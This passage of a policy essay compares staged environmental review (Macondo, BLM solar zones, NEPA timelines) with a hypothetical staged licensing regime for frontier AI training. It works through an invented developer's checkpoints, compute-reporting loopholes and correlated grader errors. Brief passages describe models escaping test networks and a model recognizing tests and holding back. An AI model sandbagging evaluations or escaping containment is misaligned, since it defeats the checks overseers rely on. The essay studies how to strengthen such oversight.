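In 2000 the agency's staff had warned that few rigs could work at such depths and that drilling a relief well might take three months. They recommended more research and proposed to evaluate ways of preventing and containing spills. The officials who approved the study decided that none of the research was urgent enough to delay drilling. Scientists published some of it over the next few years, but MMS did not use those studies in its 2007 reviews. The containment measures do not appear in any of the later reviews or in the conditions of the lease.

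The 2007 statements estimated how large a spill might be from accidents in US waters since 1964. This left out Ixtoc I, a Mexican well that leaked about 3.5 million barrels into the Gulf of Mexico in 1979 and 1980. The statements used Ixtoc to describe what oil does to turtles and birds, but not to estimate spill size. They predicted that a small spill far from land would break down before it reached shore and so do little harm. They called spills of more than 1,000 barrels "low-probability events", then three pages later put the chance of at least one in the central Gulf over 40 years at 69 to 86 percent. Alexander reports that they also put the chance of a spill of more than 10,000 barrels above 99 percent, probably for a wider area, but did not model a spill that large.

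An AI company could repeat the Ixtoc mistake by using only its own records to estimate how often models get out of test networks, leaving out the 2026 incidents at other companies.

MMS did not analyze spills when it reviewed the exploration plan, the first stage at which anyone would drill. Its environmental reviewers excluded the plan from further study because the lease-sale statement had already covered spills. But BP's plan gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day, a rate that would produce the 4,600-barrel spill in about 40 minutes. A different office at MMS compared that figure with BP's cleanup plan, in which the company said it could handle 300,000 barrels a day, but the worst-case figure did not appear in the environmental documents. Legal Planet's *New NEPA procedures for offshore drilling* (2010) comments that one part of the agency "apparently did not know (or care)" what the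 other was doing.

According to Legal Planet's *Heads in sand, oil in water* (2010), the underlying problem was that the broad statements analyzed spills only minimally and optimistically, and officials then used those statements to justify doing no analysis for the individual well. CEQ had avoided judging whether the reviews were adequate, but the Oil Spill Commission, appointed by President Obama, concluded in its *Final Report* (2011) that MMS had done no meaningful environmental review of the Macondo well. The commission also found that BP had copied part of its cleanup plan from government websites without checking it, so that a plan for the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses and sea otters.

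The exclusion dated from the 1980s, before deepwater drilling was common. It had exceptions for "relatively untested deepwater" and for new technology, but the reviewers did not apply either. MMS approved the last of the four drilling permits on the day BP applied for it, five days before the explosion. Congress had given the agency only 30 days to decide on an exploration plan. That deadline does not fully explain the missing analysis, because MMS wrote assessments of exploration plans in other regions under the same deadline.

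Judges had relied on the later stages of review. In the 1984 *False Pass* case, opponents of a lease sale off Alaska wanted a study of a 100,000-barrel spill. The Ninth Circuit thought studying smaller spills was enough at that stage, because more would be known once companies explored. In 2009 the D.C. Circuit dismissed as premature the NEPA challenge to the national leasing program that included Macondo. Each decision is defensible by itself, but the later review in this part of the Gulf was a checklist.

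A better review would probably not have prevented the explosion. The immediate causes were a bad cement job, a pressure test that the crew misread, and a blowout preventer that failed to seal the well. An impact statement written a year earlier was unlikely to catch any of them. But a better review might have made officials ask how anyone would stop a leak a mile underwater, a problem their own staff had warned about in 2000. Engineers had to design much of the containment equipment while the oil was flowing, and the industry now keeps such equipment ready.

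Officials could have exposed the gap by comparing the earlier review's worst case with the developer's latest estimate before relying on that review. If the new figure was larger, they could have refused the exclusion. The same simple check would work for an AI model. In the earlier example, the company wanted 24 unsupervised hours, but reviewers had assessed eight.

After the spill, the agency that replaced MMS required companies to submit blowout estimates and began assessing deepwater exploration plans individually. *Oil and Gas Management*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the changes at first lengthened reviews and required more staff. More recently, the government has removed the top stage of NEPA review. *Environmental Analysis*, by the current offshore agency, BOEM, explains that the national program needs no NEPA analysis because a schedule of lease sales is not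 a final decision to hold any of them. Officials still have to consider environmental effects under the offshore leasing law, but the first NEPA review now comes later.

### The Western Solar Plan

Supporters of staged review often point to solar power on federal land. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) started a broad study in 2008 and adopted the Western Solar Plan for six southwestern states in 2012. The plan designated 17 zones where the BLM wanted companies to build and barred large solar projects from about 79 million acres. A company building in one of these zones could rely on the broad study for much of its own review.

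The plan's first successful auction, for land in the Dry Lake zone near Las Vegas, raised $5.8 million. BLM approved three projects there in 2015 after reviews of less than ten months. According to pv magazine's *US government to accelerate solar development on public lands*, the agency said this was half the normal time.

That claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence for tiering because it comes from the agency that ran the program and rests on three projects. BLM had also chosen the zone because it was easy to build on, with power lines nearby and relatively few conflicts over wildlife, so a review there might have been quick under any procedure. Finding easy sites is one purpose of a broad review, but if tiering gets credit for that, the four years spent on the plan should count toward the total review time.

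Later cases fit the same pattern but don't prove it. In 2024 the Bureau of Land Management wrote only a short assessment for the Elisabeth project, on 1,400 acres inside an Arizona zone. The Libra project in Nevada, outside the zones, got a full impact statement, but it was also much larger and might have needed one even inside a zone.

*BLM's Solar Plan*, published by NRDC, an environmental group that supports the plan, calls it a success and counts about 40 projects permitted through 2022, with a capacity of 9 gigawatts. This shows that the plan did not stop construction, but not how many of those projects it helped. Solar panels became much cheaper over the same decade, states required utilities to buy more renewable power, and the plan exempted many applications that companies had already filed. There is better evidence that the plan improved decisions than that it sped them up, because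 separate project reviews could not have closed 79 million acres to development.

The Bureau of Land Management started revising its solar plan in December 2022, partly because solar technology had changed. The *Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement for Utility-Scale Solar Energy Development* (2024), published about 20 months later, extended the plan to eleven states. The agency approved the new plan in December 2024, after the original had been in use for about twelve years. A broad review can last that long when each project is a solar farm in a desert. An AI developer could expect only the parts of a review that cover slow-changing matters, such as data center security, to last even a few years.

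### How long reviews take

The best national figures are in CEQ's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), which covers 1,903 full statements. The median time from the official notice to the final statement fell from 3.6 years for statements finished in 2019 to 2.2 years for those finished in 2024. Agencies completed 118 of the 1,903, or 6 percent, within a year.

Critics more often quote an average of 4.5 years from CEQ (2020), which covered 1,276 statements published from 2010 to 2018 and also counted the time between the final statement and the decision. The median in that study was 3.5 years. A few extremely slow reviews raise the average. In the newer data, 15 statements took between 13 and 14 years.

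Both studies count calendar time, including months when nobody worked on the review because a company had changed its plans or run out of money. They also leave out reviews that agencies abandoned, so they do not show how often a long review ended a project.

These figures cannot show whether staged review is faster. CEQ does not separate programmatic statements from those for single projects, and it excludes supplements, which agencies completed for 106 actions from 2019 to 2024. The published totals also don't allow a proper test, which would add up the time for the broad review and every later review that relied on it, then compare that total with the time for similar projects that had no broad review.

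Full statements make up only about 1 percent of NEPA reviews. Data on the shorter assessments are poor, but those that the Department of Transportation started and finished between 2021 and 2023 took an average of 9.6 months. The true average is probably longer, since an assessment that took four years could not have been in that sample.

The Council on Environmental Quality found in 2020 that final environmental impact statements published from 2013 to 2018 had a median length of 447 pages and an average of 661. In 2023 Congress limited most statements to 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects, not counting appendices. A shorter main document may be easier to read but take nearly as much work to prepare.

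### How often reviews end up in court

Estimates of how often people sue over NEPA reviews vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things. In *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (2020), John Ruple and Kayla Race studied 1,499 court opinions from 2001 to 2013 and estimated that opponents challenged about one in 450 NEPA decisions. Most NEPA decisions in that period covered routine work, such as repairing a trail.

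Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson (2023) looked instead at 355 large energy and transport projects whose impact statements agencies finished between 2010 and 2018. Opponents sued over 28 percent of them, and most of the suits included a NEPA claim. The 28 percent figure is more relevant to planning a review of frontier AI models, because such a review would cover a few large, disputed projects.

The Breakthrough Institute, which favors faster permitting, examined 387 appeals court cases over environmental reviews from 2013 to 2022 in *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024). It found that agencies won about 80 percent of them, but that an average of 4.2 years passed between the publication of the review and the end of the case. Cases that reach an appeals court take longer than those that end earlier, and work sometimes continues during a lawsuit. Still, the delay can be expensive for a developer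 even when the agency wins.

These figures don't show how often opponents challenge programmatic reviews in particular. A low rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because courts dismiss many early challenges as premature, as the D.C. Circuit did with the offshore program.

### European experience

Since 2004, a European Union directive adopted in 2001 has required governments to assess the environmental effects of many public plans and programs. A separate directive covers individual projects, so a regional transport plan and a road built under it may each need an assessment.

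The European Commission evaluated the directive on plans and programs in 2019 and concluded that it had broadly achieved its aims. But results varied considerably between countries. Assessments influenced plans more when officials started them early and were willing to change the plan, and less when politicians had already made the main choices. The Commission also found some overlap between the assessments of plans and those of projects, which tiering is supposed to prevent.

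Much of this evidence came from officials, consultants and others who took part in assessments. They know the process well, but many have reasons to think it worthwhile. The evaluation could not determine what the plans would have looked like without an assessment, and it had little reliable data on costs and benefits. It reasonably supports starting early, which American judges recommended for similar reasons, but does not show how much environmental harm the directive prevented.

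### The case against environmental review

Critics argue that the delays can harm the environment as well as business. Eric Edwards and Sara Sutherland (2022), writing for the Property and Environment Research Center, a group that favors market approaches to conservation, studied Forest Service projects to reduce wildfire risk. After starting an environmental review, the agency took an average of 4.7 years to begin a controlled burn, or 7.2 years if the burn needed a full impact statement, and some forests can burn in that time. The figures include delays from weather, staffing and funding, so they overstate the effect of the review itself.

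Some clean energy developers make the same complaint. ACORE, a renewable-energy trade group, told a Senate committee that, as of June 2024, impact statements took about four years on average for projects in a federal program meant to speed up permitting. It blames part of the delay on agencies trying to "litigation-proof" their reviews.

In 1997, the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) studied the first 25 years of the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and found that agencies trying to protect themselves from lawsuits spent more time and money without necessarily producing better analysis. The review of New York's plan to charge drivers for entering central Manhattan is a recent example. Federal officials chose an environmental assessment, which is meant to be short, but it ran to more than 4,000 pages before they found no significant impact.

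Critics also say that officials write these documents after they have made up their minds. The Macondo case supports this criticism. MMS produced hundreds of pages on oil spills, but the people who approved the well did not use the one estimate that came close to the scale of the disaster. More pages would not have helped much if nobody had been responsible for carrying the important numbers into later decisions.

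### The case for it

Defenders reply that full statements are rare and that other problems cause most delays. The Center for Progressive Reform, which supports strong regulation, reviewed the research and concluded that environmental review is seldom the main reason a project is late. Projects also wait for money, land, customers and permits under other laws. This argument is fairly convincing for the average project, but less so for the large, disputed projects in Bennon and Wilson's sample.

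Stava and colleagues (2025) found evidence that reviews change projects. In about 60 percent of the 108 impact statements they examined, public comments had led agencies to make substantive changes. Agencies might have made some of those changes anyway, and a "substantive" change can still be modest, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the whole process is for show.

A review can also delay a decision until better information arrives. Around 1990 the Energy Department was under pressure to choose a design for a new reactor to make tritium, a gas used in nuclear weapons, but it had to complete an impact statement first. Before it chose, the Cold War ended and the country needed far less tritium, so the department shelved the reactor. In 1992 Energy Secretary James Watkins told Congress, "Thank God for NEPA", because without it the pressure might have forced a choice that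 was wrong for the country.

The study did not predict the end of the Cold War, and the same delay would have looked foolish if the country had needed the tritium. But the example is closer to AI development than most, because officials had to commit to an expensive technology while the need for it was changing. An AI company might similarly benefit from waiting a few weeks if new safety tests were coming soon.

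The benefits of public information are harder to measure. A published statement lets local people, scientists and other agencies point out mistakes, and it leaves a record. CEQ could reconstruct within four months what MMS had assumed about Macondo, largely because MMS had written its assumptions down. The record did not save the 11 workers who died, but it made it much harder for officials to claim afterward that nobody could have imagined a large blowout.

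There is better evidence that reviews change the details of projects than that they stop bad ones. The time reviews take is also much easier to document than the harm they prevent, which gives critics an advantage in any argument about numbers. Neither side has good data on whether dividing a review into stages helps.

### Review times and training runs

The median impact statement in 2024 took 2.2 years. In that time, a company could complete more than 11 of the 69-day training runs in the earlier examples, one after another. Even four short assessments, at 9.6 months each, would take more than three years if done in sequence.

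Federal environmental reviews take too long to use at each stage of an AI program. Even one started when training begins would finish too late to influence the model. Pausing a 70-day training run for a 30-day review would lengthen it by 43 percent. If training continued during a two-week review of a checkpoint, the company would complete another fifth of the run before the reviewers reported. For most checkpoints, reviewers would have to prepare their tests in advance and report within days.

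A broad review can still be slow if reviewers start it well before any particular model and limit it to matters that several models share, such as the security of the weights or the design of test networks. Reviewers would need to update the sections on capabilities separately, because developers would replace their best models several times even in the 20 months that the Bureau of Land Management took to revise its solar plan.

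Of these precedents, the 30-day deadline for offshore exploration plans is closest to the speed that AI would require. In the central Gulf, it led to no analysis. Elsewhere, MMS wrote assessments within the deadline, but working quickly could make them worse. In 2008 an appeals court ruled that one of them, for drilling in the Arctic, was inadequate, although it withdrew the ruling after the agency canceled its approval. A short deadline is more workable if it starts only once the developer has supplied complete information. After the spill, CEQ recommended that the offshore agency use this flexibility and keep asking Congress to remove the deadline.

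## A staged review of one AI program, worked through

Suppose a company called Alder plans to train three models over 18 months. Alder, its test scores and the agency that reviews it are all invented. The example assumes Congress has given the agency licensing power, which it does not have today, so Alder cannot pass a hold point without the agency's approval. Each training run lasts 90 days, and the table uses the same chips and prices as the earlier examples.

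| Run | Starts | Operations | Chips | Cost per day | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 1 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 96,000 | $4.6 million | $420 million |
| 2 | Month 7 | 10²⁷ | 322,000 | $15 million | $1.4 billion |
| 3 | Month 13 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 965,000 | $46 million | $4.2 billion |

The third run uses 70 percent of the program's computing, and the first uses only 7 percent. But Alder has to order most of the chips for the third run before it finishes its first model. Under the four timing factors from the breeder case, the agency should review the whole program before Alder signs that order.

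### The five reviews

| Review | What Alder submits | Question | Who decides, and how fast | Possible decisions | What carries forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Program** | Plans for all three runs, chip contracts, security, test networks, a bounding envelope, and a modest and an ambitious scenario for run 3 | Is some version of this program acceptable, and would Alder be committed to run 3 before anyone has tested model 1? | Agency's board, 60 days | Approve; approve fewer or smaller runs; refuse | Findings on security and test networks; the deferral register |
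| **Before each run** | Design, data, planned computing, forecast ranges for 40 tests, and results from the last model | Does the run fit the envelope, and can Alder protect the weights if the model meets its most ambitious target? | Agency's director, 30 days | Approve; require changes; refuse | Forecasts and limits for this run |
| **Checkpoints** at 20, 40 and 70 percent, and before the model gets tools | The saved model, computing records and test scores | Is the model developing as forecast? | Agency examiners working at Alder, 3 days | Continue; add a checkpoint; hold for up to 10 days; refer to the board | Revised forecasts |
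| **Internal use for AI research** | The model after post-training, a monitoring plan and sabotage tests | Could the model do serious harm through Alder's own systems, and would Alder notice? | Agency's board, 60 days | Approve; approve for listed tasks only; keep on a sealed network | Limits on tools, copies and unsupervised hours; records of real use |
| **Release** | The biology trial, tests of safeguards and a release plan | Is the risk from outside users acceptable if Alder releases the model this way? | Agency's board, 60 days, at the same time as the internal-use review | Approve; allow hosted access only; limit the users; refuse | Monitoring duties and evidence for the next run |

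Each period starts when Alder's file is complete. If the agency misses a deadline, the model stays at its current stage. At a mid-run checkpoint, training continues without tools or users, but only until the next checkpoint. Training is allowed to continue because one slow evaluator could otherwise leave 965,000 chips idle.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a similar series of pauses for a single national project. The first would come after engineers have finalized their plans but before training starts. At each pause, the technical teams would have to make a safety case to the project's board.

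European rules already ask for some of what Alder submits. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), companies should estimate a model's total computing before the main training run. A company that argues its model is not dangerous enough for the strictest rules should include forecast test scores in its argument. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also asks companies to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built.

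The European timetable is looser, though. After its two weeks to notify the Commission, a company gets four more weeks to confirm its safety framework. A company new to these rules that began training on the day of the estimate could confirm its framework as late as day 42, when a 90-day run would be 47 percent complete. Alder has to finish the equivalent work before training starts.

The Code lets companies reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate, and Alder can do the same. Its security finding may cover the first two runs. The third run needs ten times as many chips as the first, probably at several sites, so the agency would have to examine security again.

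Alder's program requires 22 decisions in 18 months: one for the program and seven for each run. Five such companies would need 110, or about six a month, and 60 of the 110 would be quick checkpoint decisions. That workload looks manageable if the agency can hire enough specialists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five companies at the frontier, a government assessor could be faster and more independent than a new market of private ones.

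The internal-use review would slow Alder's research. Its 60 days match the lower end of the waiting period that Amodei proposed. If Alder finishes post-training its first model on day 120, it can't count on using the model for research before day 180. The second run starts about three days later, so the first model could hardly help design the second, though it could help with the third.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that approvals like these come too late, like braking only at the edge of a cliff. Westover also thinks nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on judgment under heavy pressure to approve, and would end up officially approving dangerous models.

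Alder's reviews partly address the first objection, because the agency examines security before training and can refuse the third run at the start, but they do not address the second. In the internal-use review, the board would have to judge an argument without an accepted method for doing so, while a $6 billion program waited. Westover would prefer fixed limits, such as a six-month ban on using new models for AI research. Under that rule, Alder could not use its first model until about day 300, regardless of the test results. The agency could apply a fixed wait as a minimum and still refuse a model afterward.

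### A checkpoint far above forecast

On day 36 of the second run, 40 percent of the way through, the examiners test a checkpoint on hacking problems, and it scores 47 percent. Alder had forecast between 20 and 32 percent for this checkpoint and about 36 percent for the finished model. Under the envelope, Alder may not connect a model to the internet if it scores above 50 percent.

The result is far outside the range for a dangerous ability, so the review reopens immediately. The examiners order a hold, and evaluators repeat the test with unpublished problems in case answers to the original problems had leaked into the training data. If the score is the same, the agency reopens every conclusion that assumed the model would be a weak hacker, including those about software barriers and tools in post-training, but not its conclusions about biological data.

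The examiners also need a new forecast. The formula that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to test scores, with an assumed exponent of 0.3, gives the finished model a score of about 56 percent. The model would pass 50 percent around day 48 of training, well before the next checkpoint on day 63. This estimate is rough because the formula describes finished models, but it is a good reason to add a checkpoint on day 45.

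It is less clear whether Alder may continue training once the model passes 50 percent. The limit applies to connecting the model to the internet, but a thief could steal the model even if Alder never connects it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes a similar gap in a company policy that halts development only after a model has passed the critical threshold, when a dangerous model may already exist. The paper recommends a plan for pausing earlier.

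The agency should therefore have set a lower score at which training would stop unless Alder's security had reached a stated level. Choosing that score is difficult, since each unnecessary day of delay costs Alder $15 million. The rules also don't specify how much one bad forecast should reduce confidence in the other 39, which Alder's engineers made in the same way.

### An unplanned post-training phase

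Alder's first model has a limit of 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations, including post-training, and Alder has used 3 × 10²⁶. After the agency approves the model for internal use, a competitor releases a better one. Alder plans to respond with another 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations of reinforcement learning, which would bring the total to 3.8 × 10²⁶.

The envelope covers this case, so Alder has to stop at the limit and apply for a variance. It cannot present the work as a small new project, because the work uses the same weights and falls within 12 months of the last full review. Staff can keep using the approved version, but only the test team can use the new one until evaluators have repeated the tests.

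The agency still has to find out about the extra work, which would take about 24 days on the first run's chips. Comparing totals may not reveal it, because the Commission's guidelines allow a 30 percent error in a company's estimate. A company that reported 3 × 10²⁶ could reach 3.8 × 10²⁶ without its estimate looking unreasonable.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In its example, 64 percent of computing goes to capabilities research and 19 percent to serving customers. Alder's disclosures would have to list each model separately, because if it did the extra work in month 12, with nearly all the third run's chips installed, the work would take only about 8 percent of one month's computing and could easily go unnoticed in a general research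 total.

The rules have a gap for smaller phases. If the extra phase were 5 percent of the size of the main run, like DeepSeek's, it would add 0.15 × 10²⁶ operations, which is within the limit and too little to trigger a check based on a 10 percent increase. Evaluators would still compare the new version with the last one that had a full review, but they might miss an ability that their tests do not cover.

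The new method could also make the second model more capable than Alder forecast. A large improvement should clearly reopen the second run's approval. But engineers improve their methods every week, and nobody can say in advance which improvements are large enough to justify reopening it.

### A smaller model from an affiliate

Birch, which has the same owner as Alder, trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens generated by Alder's first model, which has about 1.6 trillion parameters. Under the Commission's guidelines, Birch counts the computing used to generate private training text, including text it throws away, but not the computing Alder used to train the larger model.

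| How Birch prepares the text | Operations counted | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything the large model writes | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Keeps the best tenth | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Keeps the best tenth and makes all the text public | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | No |

The second row is sensible, because careful selection can make the small model better. The third is a possible loophole, because the guidelines exclude the computing used to write publicly accessible text. The Commission might not accept text published to qualify for that exclusion, but the guidelines do not address this. New York's lawmakers have dropped their own provision on distillation, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

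Alder's review does not depend on these totals. Birch is under common control with Alder and is training on the first model's outputs within 12 months, so its model belongs to the program unless the companies show that the two projects are independent. Evaluators can reuse some findings about the first model but have to test Birch's safeguards separately. Birch cannot publish the weights without a release decision.

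The answer would be much less clear if Birch were an ordinary customer, or a startup in which Alder owned 30 percent, because the rule on common control would probably not apply. Alder could forbid customers to train on its model's outputs and look for anyone buying trillions of tokens, but it could not submit a customer's model for review. The agency would need authority over the customer, and a computing threshold would be a poor way to decide when to use that authority.

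### How much time the checkpoints take

If Alder stopped training for three days at each of the four checkpoints, a 90-day run would take 102 days, about 13 percent longer. With the chips idle, the 12 days would cost about $56 million in the first run and $556 million in the third. Alder could reduce the loss by using the chips to serve customers.

Testing while training continues avoids this delay, but the model changes before the results arrive. In three days, the first run adds 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for an entire model, and the third run adds 10²⁶, California's threshold.

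A bad result will sometimes require a longer hold under either method. If one checkpoint in ten leads to a ten-day hold, the four checkpoints add an average of four days per run. The average total delay is then 16 days if Alder stops for every test and four if it stops only after bad results.

During the main run, Alder can reasonably keep training while it tests a checkpoint, because the model has no tools or users. If a test goes badly, Alder can return to the saved checkpoint and lose three days of computing. The main added danger is theft of a more capable model, which the security review before the run has to cover. Alder should stop training for the test at the last checkpoint, because it is about to give the model tools, and returning to an earlier copy would not undo a break-in. That three-day stop and an average of four days for longer holds add up to seven days, or about 8 percent.

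### How much the checks catch

Suppose each of four checks catches 70 percent of dangers. If their errors are independent, all four miss a danger only 0.8 percent of the time (0.3⁴ = 0.0081), so together they catch about 99 percent. If they all miss the same dangers, the last three add nothing and the four together catch 70 percent.

Most real checks fall between these extremes. In a simple model, the checks share one result in a fraction *c* of cases and are independent in the rest, which makes *c* the correlation between any two checks. The chance that all four miss is then 0.3*c* + 0.0081(1 − *c*).

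| Correlation | Chance that all four miss | Dangers caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 96% |
| 0.39 | 12% | 88% |
| 1 | 30% | 70% |

The value of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), in which nine AI models judged the same 1,000 items. Because their errors were correlated, the nine together provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. The correlation may differ for tests of dangerous abilities, but evaluators often use AI models to grade those tests too.

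At a correlation of 0.39, adding more checks of the same kind hardly helps, because even a thousand of them together would miss almost 12 percent of dangers. Adding one independent check that catches only half of all dangers would raise the share caught from 88 to 94 percent. The agency should therefore prefer a test whose weaknesses differ from those of the existing checks, even if it catches fewer dangers on its own.

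If Alder's agency tested the model four times with the same hacking problems, a model that recognized them as a test and held back might do so every time. The agency could instead combine a hacking test, a trial with human volunteers, an inspection of the training data, and an examination of the model's internal workings. The last two do not depend on the model behaving as it would outside a test.

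The reviewers also need to differ in more than their employers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that two organizations can be technically, managerially and financially independent but still share blind spots because they use the same AI model. Choosing graders from different developers helps, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar mistakes. But it also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. Using the best model from each of Alder's competitors may therefore provide less variety than it appears to.

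The agency can measure how much two reviewers' errors overlap by planting 100 known faults and comparing which ones each reviewer misses. If each misses 30 and their errors are independent, both should miss about nine of the same faults, so together they should catch about 91. If they miss 25 of the same faults, together they catch only 75, and the agency should replace one of them.

Overlap is harder to measure on faults that nobody planted. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers, by counting the contradictions that models share. But models that make the same error consistently produce no contradictions to count, so agreement among reviewers can be misleading.

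Independent checks also produce more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags a harmless model 5 percent of the time, at least one of four independent checks will flag it 19 percent of the time, while four identical checks will still flag it 5 percent of the time. If each false alarm causes a ten-day hold, the extra alarms would cost Alder an average of about $63 million in the third run, or 1.5 percent of that run's cost.
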